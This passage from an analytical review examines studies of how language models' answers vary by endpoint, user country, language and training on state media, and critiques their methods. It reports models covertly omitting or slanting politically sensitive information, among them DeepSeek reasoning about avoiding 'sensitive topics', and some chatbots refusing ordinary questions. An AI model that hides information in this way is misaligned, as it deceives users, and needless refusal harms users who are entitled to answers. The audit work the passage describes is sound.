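In a more direct comparison, Lipphardt and colleagues' 12-country study tested the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 both through DeepSeek's API and on the researchers' own server.

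| Result | DeepSeek's API | Researchers' server |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive answers, all subjects | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| Refusals, all subjects | 3.5% | 4% |
| Refusals and evasive answers, religion in China | 41.4% | About 24% |

The paper's abstract and conclusion contradict these figures, which come from its results section. Both state that V3 restricted its answers more on the researchers' server than through the API. That is true only of refusals, where the gap was half a percentage point. The results, including the gap on religion in China, consistently show more evasive answers through the API, so the abstract and conclusion probably have the direction reversed.

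The researchers suggested that DeepSeek's online service may have additional safety layers. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. The researchers left both the API and the local copy at their default settings, which may have differed, and did not repeat the questions. They also sent API requests from 12 countries but ran the local copy in one place.

The gap of about 17 points on religion in China is better evidence for a restriction on particular subjects, because a difference in general settings would probably affect other subjects too. However, the researchers chose this result from groups of questions on which the models disagreed most. A new test of the same subject, with matched settings and each question repeated, would show whether the gap is real.

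### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Comparisons between routes assume that each route uses the same weights. A host can change the weights without telling anyone, for example by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with less precision to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check for this using a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of results could have come from the same source. The test compares answers from two endpoints, the addresses at which programs reach a model.

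The tester sends the same prompts to endpoints A and B and collects several answers to each. The null hypothesis is that both endpoints produce every possible answer with the same probability. The test then compares answers to the same prompt in pairs. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is:

MMD = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

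If endpoints A and B behave identically, answers from A should resemble answers from B as much as answers from the same endpoint resemble each other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) should be close to zero. Gao and colleagues measured similarity with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token (a word or piece of a word).

Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Endpoint A answers "yes" three times and "no" once, while B answers "yes" once and "no" three times. Half of the pairs within A match, as do half of those within B. Six of the 16 pairs between A and B match, so their average similarity is 0.375. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

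To find out whether 0.25 is unusual, the tester can mix the eight answers and randomly divide them into two groups of four. Of the 70 possible divisions, 34 give an MMD of at least 0.25, so the p-value is 34/70, or about 0.49. The test therefore provides no evidence that the endpoints differ. With 40 answers from each endpoint in the same proportions, the p-value would be far below 0.001.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the model had been trained only briefly on computer code and the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. A tester may therefore detect changed weights without knowing which subject the fine-tuning covered.

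Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per test. Because Meta publishes the weights, they could compare each endpoint with the original model. An endpoint failed only if it differed from the original at both of two common levels of precision. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed them all. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

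Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from Meta's weights about as much as that model differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, and Gao and colleagues did not test for political restrictions.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a later test by Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the API and typically 100 from a trusted local copy of the model, then uses the local model's probabilities to rank the API's answer among the local ones. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely over many prompts, so too many high or low ranks point to a difference. Because the test needs the local model's probabilities, it can't check a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT against its original weights. Gao and colleagues' test needs only the answers, so it can also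 compare two regional endpoints of a closed model directly.

### What a failed regional test would show

Suppose a company offers the same model through endpoints in Frankfurt and Singapore. If the test finds a difference, the endpoints probably produce different distributions of answers to the chosen prompts. This does not show that one endpoint censors more or that a law is responsible, because the company may have quantized the model in Singapore to save money or installed an update there first. A watermark used only in Europe could also make the test find a difference, even if the meaning of the answers stayed the same.

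A pass would not prove that the endpoints are identical, because the test can miss small differences and its result applies only to the prompts used. If Singapore had a filter for questions about its government, a test with Wikipedia passages about films would probably not detect it.

Testers can narrow the cause by running the test on neutral and sensitive prompts separately. A null test on each endpoint would show how often the test raises false alarms. If the Frankfurt and Singapore endpoints differ on neutral prompts, the cause is probably general, such as quantization or another model version. If they differ only on sensitive prompts, a filter or a special instruction becomes more likely. The tester would then need to read the answers to see whether one endpoint refuses more questions or leaves out more facts.

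## Comparing the same model from different countries

A company can treat users differently by country even when they all use the same app or endpoint. It can usually tell the country from the internet address a request comes from. It can then block the request, apply a local filter, add the country to the system prompt, or pass the request to a regional server with another version of the model. Companies do restrict functions by country, as X did when it geoblocked some Grok images. To find such differences in text answers, researchers send the same questions to the same model from several countries. The main test of this kind is the 12-country study that Lipphardt and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026.

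### The statements and the models

Lipphardt and colleagues chose the countries by their internet freedom scores from Freedom House, an American research organization. It rated China, Iran, Cuba, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Turkey "not free", India and Brazil "partly free", and South Africa, the United States and Germany "free".

The researchers then collected 1,118 statements and questions that they expected models to restrict. Of these, 550 concerned politics, 228 religion and 120 sexuality. Another 114 were hate speech, and 106 were unsafe for other reasons, such as questions about building bombs. Most were specific to a particular country. For example, one Chinese statement was a complaint that the country had declined since Liu He became vice premier.

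The researchers translated the statements into 13 languages and used every language from every country, so they could separate the effects of location and language. Before each statement, they told the model in a short instruction that it was an expert at responding to statements.

Sending every statement would have cost about ten times as much, so the researchers used a sample. From each group, such as political statements about Germany, they picked ten statements by hand for every model and country, then drew up to ten more at random. The study still produced over 700,000 answers, took about three and a half months and cost €5,104. Only €100 of that went on the VPN subscriptions that supplied the foreign internet addresses.

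The study covered 15 models, but it could detect an effect of location only in the eight that the researchers reached through the developers' APIs. They ran the other seven, and a second copy of DeepSeek-V3, on their own servers in one place.

Three commercial models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. Two of them and the researchers' own classifier voted on whether it was evasive, and the majority decided. The figures below count both refusals and evasive answers as "restricted".

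### Russia's higher average

Requests from Russia received restricted answers 33.0% of the time, the highest rate of any country, compared with an average of 29.8%. After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, Russia's rate was significantly higher than that of every other country except Cuba and Iran. The researchers suggested that regulation, culture or infrastructure might explain Russia's higher rate.

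Russia was only 3.2 percentage points above the average. This was 2.37 standard deviations, so one standard deviation between countries was about 1.4 points. In the slides for their conference talk, Lipphardt and colleagues describe the effect of location as small, that of language as large, and those of topic and model choice as the largest.

The paper's abstract reports a larger figure, relative differences of up to 60% "across locations", but its example compares evasive answers in two languages, German and Zulu. In relative terms, Russia's rate was only about 11% above the average.

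Russian law also explains the pattern poorly. If it had caused the difference, the effect would probably have been clearest for political statements. Instead, from Russia, the rate for political statements was 15% below average, while the rate for religious statements was 5% above average.

### Different models answered in different countries

A simpler explanation is that Russia's average came from different models. Lipphardt and colleagues checked which APIs answered from each country:

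| Vantage point | Models that answered |
|---|---|
| United States, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | All eight |
| Russia | DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 2 |
| China | DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Cuba, Iran | DeepSeek-V3 |

Of the 96 combinations of eight models and 12 countries, 24 produced no answers. This is the clearest effect of location in the study. Because of these missing answers, the averages for Russia, China, Cuba and Iran aren't comparable with those for the other eight countries.

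Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest overall rate of restricted answers, 38.4%, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest, 20.6%. Claude answered from Russia and GPT-4.1 did not. This alone could raise Russia's average, as an invented example with four models shows:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 20% | 24% | 30% | 38% | 28% |
| Country Y | Unavailable | Unavailable | 30% | 38% | 34% |
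| Country Z | 28% | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable | 28% |

Models C and D behave exactly the same in countries X and Y, but country Y's average restriction rate is 6 points higher because the two least restrictive models are missing there. Missing models can also hide a real difference. Model A's restriction rate is 8 points higher in country Z than in country X, yet both countries average 28%.

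The choice of models could account for the whole gap in Russia's result, based on a rough check using the study's figures. Across all locations, DeepSeek's API gave restricted answers about 30% of the time and Claude about 38%. The paper doesn't state a combined rate for Grok 2, but it must lie between the lowest and highest rates, 20.6% and 38.4%. If all three models behaved in Russia as they did elsewhere, and each gave the same number of answers, Russia's average would be between about 30% and 36%. The observed 33.0% is in the middle of this range.

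This doesn't prove that location had no effect. To find out, a researcher could compare Russia with the other countries using only the answers from DeepSeek, Claude and Grok. Lipphardt and colleagues have published all the answers they collected, so others can do this without sending new requests.

The problem affects some of their other results too. From China, models restricted answers to hate speech 54.5% more often than average, but only DeepSeek and the two Gemini models answered there. Models restricted answers to political statements 38.3% more often than average from Germany and 34.1% more often from Brazil. The choice of models is a less likely explanation for these results, because all eight models answered from both countries. However, the paper does not identify the models or statements behind the two figures.

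### Gemini on German politics

Comparing the same model's answers from different countries removes this problem. If Gemini is generally cautious, that caution affects its answers in both countries equally and cancels out when a researcher subtracts one country's rate from the other's.

Lipphardt and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash restricted its answers to statements about German politics over 50% of the time when the request came from India, compared with about 35% for Germany and about 29% for Brazil. The difference between India and Brazil was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

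This is better evidence than Russia's average, but it comes from only 20 statements about German politics. Each was tested in 13 languages, which gives 260 answers per country. If all 260 were independent, the 95% interval for the gap of about 21 points between India and Brazil would run from roughly 13 to 29 points. But translations of one statement tend to get similar answers. If every statement got the same answer in all 13 languages, each country would have only 20 independent answers, and the interval would run from about −9 to 51 points. The true uncertainty lies between these extremes, and the researchers do not mention adjusting for the similarity between translations.

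Some of the statements may also have differed between countries, because half of the 20 were chosen at random. If the researchers drew a new sample for each country, India's set could have been more provocative than Brazil's by chance.

The researchers also chose this example, from 352 combinations of 44 statement groups and eight models, because it varied strongly with location. The most extreme results among so many are usually less extreme in a new test.

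The order of the countries doesn't suggest a legal cause either. India has no obvious reason to restrict answers about German politics more than Germany does, and the rate from Germany lies between the other two. Differences between Google's servers or versions of the model, or chance, could produce this pattern.

A new test would take only 840 requests. It would send each of the full collection's 56 statements about German politics five times each from India, Germany and Brazil, all in one language. If the tester sent each statement from all three countries within minutes and the gap remained, chance and model updates would become much less likely explanations.

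DeepSeek's API would allow the broadest comparison because it was the only one that answered requests from all 12 countries. Lipphardt and colleagues compared the API's average rate with their local copy's, but did not report whether the API's rates differed significantly between countries.

### Naming the user's country in the prompt

A model may also adapt its answers if the service tells it where the user is. To test this, the researchers ran Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on their own server and told it in the instruction that the statement came from a user in one of the same 12 countries. They found no significant difference in the rate of restricted answers.

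In his dissertation, *Towards a better understanding of under-explored facets of Internet censorship*, the study's first author, Lipphardt (2025), attributes the differences between countries in the online models to restrictions that companies apply by location. He concludes that training data is probably not the cause.

Qwen 2.5 alone is weak support for this conclusion, especially since it was not among the eight models that the researchers tested from different countries. Gemini or Claude might respond differently to the name of a country. The result also doesn't rule out ordinary technical causes, such as one server receiving an update earlier than others.

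Qwen's share of evasive answers to hate speech also varied with the country named, from 51% to 62%. If this 11-point range is due to chance, chance could also explain much of the 15-point gap between India and Germany in Gemini's answers. Otherwise, Qwen's answers did depend on the user's country.

### What a VPN can and cannot imitate

The researchers used virtual private networks (VPNs) instead of traveling to the 12 countries. A VPN sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. If someone in Germany connects through a server in Brazil, a website receives the Brazilian server's address.

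VPN companies sometimes misreport where their servers are, so Lipphardt and colleagues checked the servers' IP addresses against a location database. They used AdGuardVPN for China, ExpressVPN for Cuba and Iran, and ProtonVPN for the other nine countries. For China, Cuba and Iran, a difference in how a service treats the VPN company's servers could therefore look like a difference in how it treats the country.

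The connection used for a test can also affect how quickly a model answers. DeepSeek took about 50 seconds on average to answer requests from Turkey, twice its overall average. The researchers suspected a problem with regional infrastructure, routing or the VPN.

A VPN changes the internet address but not the user's phone number, payment card or account history. The paper doesn't mention separate accounts for each country. A company that applies restrictions by account, as WeChat did by 2016, would therefore have treated all the requests alike.

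Local volunteers would provide more realistic connections, but they are harder to find where restrictions are likely to be strongest. *ICLab* (2019) describes a system for measuring internet censorship that used VPNs for 264 of its 281 vantage points and had volunteers in only 13 countries. Access was harder to get in "not free" countries because operating there was often too risky for VPN companies or volunteers.

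### Other limits of the study

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared countries only through APIs, not the apps that most people use. In a separate test in October 2025, the researchers put 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the web chat and the API, all from one place in California. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, classed 18% of each model's web answers as restricted, compared with 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of GPT-5's. With only 100 statements, the 5-point gap for GPT-5 could easily be chance. This test did not compare locations, but it is a reason not to assume that app users in Russia or India would see the rates measured through an API.

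The main study also used no control questions and did not repeat its statements, so general caution or chance could explain some of the differences between countries. The authors list both limits in their slides.

Timing may also have affected the answers. Collecting them took about three months, and the paper does not specify whether all countries were tested at the same time. The researchers requested Claude and Grok using model names that ended in "latest" instead of a date, so the versions could have changed during the test.

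The scoring makes the rates hard to interpret. Many of the prompts were opinions rather than questions, so there was no obvious full answer to withhold. When a user praised anorexia and Gemini replied that it could not agree, the scorers counted the reply as restricted because it was an "ethical objection". According to the instructions printed in Lipphardt's dissertation, the commercial scorers also counted answers that contained false claims, asked for clarification or went off topic. The 33.0% for Russia therefore doesn't measure how often models refused or evaded requests for information.

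The researchers' own classifier in *Dual Standards*, which also counted polite disagreement as evasive, agreed with human judges on only about 60% of the answers. This was partly because the people compared pairs of answers while the classifier judged each answer alone. In the main study, the classifier's judgment decided a result only if at least one commercial model agreed.

These scoring problems matter less when a researcher compares one model across countries, because the scorers received the statement and the answer but not the user's location. The mistakes don't cancel out in the comparison between Russia and the average, because different models answered, and some may argue with hateful users more often than others.

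All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Even a reliable difference between countries in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers would not show how a later Gemini model behaves.

### Other tests from several countries

Ablove and colleagues also tested whether location mattered in their study of five Chinese chat services. They ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan between 19 and 24 February 2025 and found no difference in how the services blocked questions and answers, according to an automated summary of the paper by Lantern, which makes software for bypassing internet censorship. Lantern also reports that Kimi and Baidu-Chat used identical server addresses in all three places, and that DeepSeek used the same two addresses in each.

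This suggests that these companies did not run separate versions for the three places. The test cannot show whether people in mainland China got stricter treatment, because none of the three places is there. It also took place before DeepSeek released the version of V3 that Lipphardt and colleagues used, so it doesn't check their results.

Most of the other large studies did not compare the same model's answers from different countries. The two closest earlier studies that Lipphardt and colleagues list, by Noels and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues, each used one location. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, the Board varied the country its questions were about but sent them from Australia.

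No published study appears to have compared consumer chatbot apps in several countries using local accounts, although such a test would come closest to what ordinary users experience. A tester would need an account registered in each of at least two countries and an internet connection in each, and could then try every account on every connection. If the answers changed with the connection, the company would probably be using the internet address. If they changed with the account, the phone number, payment details or country of registration would be more likely causes.

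## Comparing answers in different languages

Testing a chatbot in several languages is easier than testing it from several countries, because it requires translators rather than foreign connections and accounts. But language is a poor proxy for location, since someone writing in Chinese may be in Toronto, and someone in Shanghai may well write in English.

Changing the language of a question changes at least three other things, even when the user stays in one place. The model draws more heavily on its training text in that language, much of which may come from a single country. Its skill changes, since most models were trained on far more English than Zulu. It may also tailor its answer to a different reader, such as someone in Denmark when the question is in Danish. A filter can depend on the language too, if its keyword list contains only Chinese terms.

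Lipphardt and colleagues found that location affects answers less than language does, so a tester who uses language as a substitute for location could greatly overestimate the effect of location.

### Chinese state media in the training text

A government that controls its press also controls much of the text from which models learn the country's language. In six studies, most of them about China, Waight, Yang and colleagues examined how this control can influence models (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026).

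The researchers first looked for five-word sequences shared between state-coordinated media, meaning news that the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripted or that the state selected, and the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers use to train models. About 3.1 million documents matched. They make up 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection, about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share of matches reached 24%. State media may therefore influence what a model learns about Xi Jinping far more than what it learns about cooking.

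OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data and could have removed state media from it, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorized any. They gave each model the first half of each of 2,000 distinctive phrases, 1,000 from state-coordinated media and 1,000 from general web text, and checked how closely its continuation matched the original. Five models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the web phrases. The completed phrases were probably in the training data, though not necessarily from a state website. The test doesn't show that they changed the models' political answers.

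According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, newer models completed more of the phrases, but they were tested slightly differently. The researchers instructed them to continue the text without commentary and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The researchers also counted a match anywhere in the continuation, so longer continuations had more chances to include one.

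### Further training on state news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained Meta's open-weights model Llama 2 13B further on Chinese state media. They chose this model because its original training data contained almost none, according to Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026). They then asked the original and retrained models the same political questions in Chinese and recorded which answer was more favorable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had no effect, each model would give the more favorable answer about half the time.

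After training on only 6,400 scripted news documents, the retrained model gave the more favorable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 documents, the model answered that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy".

This is the study's best evidence that state media can cause a difference, because the researchers controlled what the model learned. But the 80% overstates the effect of the state's wording. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that training on unscripted state media or on general web text from CulturaX also made the answers more favorable, though less than scripted news did. Some of the change therefore came from the further training itself, or from state media within the web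 text.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* also cautions that models are more sensitive to documents they have seen recently. The same documents would therefore probably affect a model less if the developer had mixed them into the original training data.

The training also affected answers in other languages, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share characters with simplified Chinese. A comparison between Chinese and English can therefore understate the influence of state media, which may also affect the English answers.

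### Chinese and English answers from commercial models

Waight and colleagues could not retrain ChatGPT or Claude, so they asked both models the same questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers into one language, randomized their order, and had another language model judge which answer reflected more positively on the leader or institution in question.

Osmonbekov reports that the answer in Chinese was more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These percentages don't measure how much more favorable the Chinese answers were. A model that added one polite sentence to every Chinese answer could score higher than one that praised the government lavishly in half of them.

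In the main results, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, which could have biased the results. However, nine people who did not know the answers' original language also found the Chinese one more favorable in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern held for questions that real users had asked chatbots, and for questions about Russia and North Korea.

Chinese law is unlikely to be a direct cause, because the Interim Measures don't apply to American companies that don't serve the mainland public. Differences in the training text are a better explanation, but the audit of commercial models can't rule out others, such as human trainers who rated Chinese answers by different standards.

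The original models are now outdated, so the researchers repeated the comparison with nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 828 questions about six countries. According to *Model Audit*, all nine models gave more favorable answers about China in Chinese.

In the original study, the judge compared a refusal with the answer in the other language, and the refusal usually lost because it contained nothing positive. In this repeat, the researchers dropped any question that the model refused in either language.

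How refusals are scored can reverse a result. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions in both languages and refuses the other 20 only in Chinese. Among the 80, the Chinese answer is more favorable to the government 48 times. The new rule excludes the refusals, so the score is 48/80, or 60%, and the chatbot appears more favorable in Chinese. The old rule counts the refusals as losses for Chinese, so the score is 48/100, or 48%, and the chatbot appears slightly less favorable in Chinese.

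Neither rule is neutral, because the old one mixes refusals with praise and the new one removes the questions the model was most likely to refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in at least one language and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%, so the new rule leaves out more than a fifth of the test for each model. Reporting the refusal rate for each language beside the score would solve most of this problem.

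### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears elsewhere. According to Hendrix's *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (2026), they needed languages spoken mainly in one country, so they chose 37 countries where at least 70% of a language's speakers live. This rule excludes languages such as Spanish, whose speakers live in many countries with different governments and news media.

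Researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet 6,051 questions about leaders, institutions and countries, in English and in the main language of the country concerned. They then compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favorable than those in English. In countries with a free press, answers in the two languages differed little, and in some cases those in the local language were slightly less favorable.

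This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ in other ways that could affect a model. Turkmen, for example, has far less text online than Norwegian. A model with poor Turkmen may write a short, bland answer about Turkmenistan's president, and the judge may rate it as more favorable than a detailed English answer that covers repression. To check for this, a tester could ask the model about Norway's prime minister in Turkmen. If that answer is also unusually favorable, weak language skill is a better explanation than Turkmen state media.

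The researchers repeated this study with newer models and again excluded refusals. Refusal rates ranged from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the scores for different models are based on different sets of questions. According to *Cross-National Audit*, the researchers found refusals by searching for common Chinese and English refusal phrases. The search could miss a refusal in Vietnamese unless it also covered the refusal's translation.

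The researchers have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence the models through their media. A government that censors its newspapers to control its own citizens could produce the same effect unintentionally. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, extends the search for such text to many more countries. It also examines what happens when a model retrieves these articles while answering, which could still happen if state media were removed from the training data.

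### When the English answer is also slanted

DeepSeek V4 Pro had a fairly small gap between languages. Its Chinese answers about China were more favorable than its English ones in 59% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap was small because its English answers were already favorable to China. In English, it described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", the Communist Party's own term.

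To detect this kind of slant, Waight and colleagues also compared models with one another. *Cross-Model Audit* describes how they treated each model in each language as a player in a tournament, which gave 18 players for nine models. A judge compared pairs of answers, and a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from their wins and losses, placed all 18 on one scale. The method gives each player a strength *s*, and the probability that player *i* beats player *j* is:

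*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

On questions about China, the odds were about 40 to 1 that V4 Pro would give a more favorable answer than the average model, which means it would do so in about 98% of comparisons (40/41). A tester who looked only at the gap between languages would have ranked V4 Pro among the less worrying models.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, found a DeepSeek model more biased in English than in Chinese and put the size of the bias at 40 percentage points. If training text were the only cause, the bias should be stronger in Chinese, because government views dominate mainland Chinese writing more than English writing. The study suggests that the developer may have trained the model to promote China's position abroad, but calls this speculative. DW saw the opposite pattern in DeepSeek's app, where the English answer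 about Taiwan was far more balanced before it disappeared. The two tests may have used different versions of DeepSeek and accessed it in different ways, so neither establishes a general rule about it.

Researchers can also compare answers in the two Chinese scripts. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. If the training text causes a slant, the slant should be weaker in traditional Chinese, even though the language is largely the same. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that both R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high produced less propaganda in traditional than in simplified Chinese, and almost none in English.

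In traditional Chinese, the study classed 29 of R1's 1,200 answers as propaganda, compared with 19 of o3-mini-high's. That difference is small enough to be chance. But o3-mini-high, an American model, also showed the pattern, which suggests that a slant in Chinese does not require a Chinese developer.

DeepSeek's reasoning also suggests that something other than training text influenced its answers. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, researchers asked several models to rate world leaders. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, especially in simplified Chinese. Its reasoning about Xi routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and its final answers left them out. Fine-tuning or a hidden instruction could produce such remarks, but a shortage of critical text would not.

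### Refusals and omissions in six languages

State media can make a model's answers more favorable without making it refuse. Noels and colleagues measured refusals and omissions instead. They asked each model to "tell me about" 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists and other political figures in every official UN language the model supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals.

The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused far more often in Russian than in most other languages. This fits a restriction aimed at a domestic audience. The pattern for other models fits it less well:

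| Models | Language with the most refusals |
|---|---|
| GigaChat and YandexGPT (Russia) | Russian, and for YandexGPT also Spanish |
| DeepSeek and Qwen (China), Mistral (France) | Arabic |
| Claude and GPT-4o (United States) | Chinese |

A French company and two Chinese ones have no obvious common reason to restrict Arabic speakers. Weaker Arabic or general caution more likely caused the refusals, especially since some of them were statements that the model had no information about the person.

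The researchers also sorted refusals by form, which helps to show where they came from. DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes returned an error instead of an answer. GigaChat, YandexGPT and, rarely, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan gave the same stock text to questions about different people. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, for example, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and offered a search link. Errors and stock text both suggest a filter. Other refusals varied in wording, as text written by the model itself does.

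Refusal rates varied with the birthplace of the person asked about as well as with the language. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often to answer about people born in China, and the Russian models refused most often about people born in Russia. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries, so high refusal rates for domestic figures are not limited to models from authoritarian states.

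Omissions were harder to measure. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. In English, GPT-4o left out a widely mentioned crime for 9% of the 310 accused figures from developed countries other than the United States. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but left out much more, so its low refusal rate is misleading.

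The results for China are uncertain because few figures qualified. The models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 people born there, so a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Answer length also matters, because short answers leave out many things that have nothing to do with politics. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT had the highest omission rates, but their answers were on average well under half as long as DeepSeek's.

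### Russia's Alice on Kosovo and the Balkans

In 2025 the fact-checking platform Hibrid.info compared Alice, a consumer assistant from the Russian company Yandex, with ChatGPT and DeepSeek's chatbot. Its researchers wrote 100 questions on Kosovo's independence, the wars in the Western Balkans, and disputed territories elsewhere, such as Crimea and Cyprus. They asked each question in a new conversation, then checked the answers for accuracy and measured how similar they were in meaning.

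Mehmeti, who led the study, reports in *When chatbots become ‘answer engines’* (2026) that most answers were broadly accurate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most accurate and often gave similarly worded answers, especially on Kosovo. Alice refused and evaded the most questions and was the least accurate on politically sensitive subjects. DeepSeek's similarity to ChatGPT shows that a Chinese chatbot is not necessarily restricted on subjects that matter less to Beijing.

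The researchers then asked three of the questions, in English, from Kosovo, Albania, North Macedonia, Montenegro, Serbia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Answers from ChatGPT and DeepSeek remained fairly stable. Alice answered in Russian in some countries, refused in others, and sometimes mixed languages within one answer. Russian is not an official language in any of the six countries, so its use was unlikely to be an adaptation to local users.

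Mehmeti's test is close to the missing comparison of consumer chatbots across countries, but it is small. Three questions asked once from each of six countries would give 18 answers per chatbot, and Mehmeti does not mention repeats or say whether the accounts were local. Alice may just be unreliable in English, and so could give three different kinds of answer to the same question even from one place. The study found no evidence of coordination between the chatbots' developers and political actors.

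Because the location test used only English, it can't show how Alice answers questions in Russian. A better test would ask Alice the same questions about Crimea and Kosovo in Russian, Ukrainian and English from one location, with control questions in each language. If Alice refused more often in Russian than in the other languages, but only on questions about Crimea, that would suggest a political restriction, since Russian should be its best language.

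### Which country's rules a chatbot assumes

Some answers differ between languages because the chatbot tailors them to the user's likely country. A person who asks in Chinese how income tax works probably wants to know about China. A chatbot that assumes so will often be right, but it will be wrong when a Chinese speaker in Canada is asking about Canadian tax.

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) measured how often models make this assumption. They wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", each in English and Chinese. They gave these to four American and three Chinese models under three conditions: with no added system prompt, with one asking for a helpful and concise answer, and with one demanding a single answer. This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual reader recorded which country's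 rules each answer described, without knowing which model had written it.

| System prompt | Models | English prompts answered with US rules | Chinese prompts answered with China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | American | 29.2% | 42.9% |
| None added | Chinese | 16.1% | 61.7% |
| Helpful and concise | American | 30.0% | 44.6% |
| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 18.9% | 46.1% |
| Single answer | American | 69.6% | 58.8% |
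| Single answer | Chinese | 81.1% | 46.1% |

Most of the remaining answers compared several countries or stayed general. Answers to Chinese prompts gave American rules at most 5.6% of the time, and answers to English prompts gave China's rules at most 7.8% of the time.

The developer's country mattered much less than the language of the prompt. When they had to give a single answer, the Chinese models assumed American rules for English prompts even more often than the American models did. All seven models showed the pattern under all three conditions.

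The size of the effect is less certain. Without an added system prompt, American models described China's rules 42.5 percentage points more often in Chinese than in English, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 65 points. Wang and Suresh calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the models and prompts in their data. There were only four American models, and they differed considerably, so the result depends heavily on which ones each sample includes. A second reader checked 150 of the answers and chose the same label for 125, so some classifications were debatable.

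Wang and Suresh could not determine the cause. One possible cause they suggest is that English text about taxes or unions often refers to American institutions, and Chinese text to those of mainland China. Hidden instructions from the companies could also explain the pattern in the models accessed through APIs. But the three models the researchers ran on their own machines showed it too, so in those models the assumption must come from training.

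Such an assumption can cause harm, for example if a Canadian follows American tax rules. It still differs from a political restriction, which the user cannot lift by naming a country. If the Chinese speaker in Canada adds "in Canada" to the question, a capable model can give the Canadian rules.

Testers can check whether a model is assuming a different country for each language or leaving information out in one of them. They ask a question in both languages, first without naming a country and then naming the same one. Suppose a chatbot describes American law when asked about free speech in English and Chinese law when asked in Chinese. The tester then asks about free speech in China in both languages. If both answers mention the constitutional guarantee and the prosecution of government critics, the first difference came only from an assumption about the reader's country. If the Chinese answer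 still leaves out the prosecutions, people who read Chinese get less information, wherever they live. The cause could be a rule, a filter or training text that seldom mentions the prosecutions.

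## Restrictions that reach users in other countries

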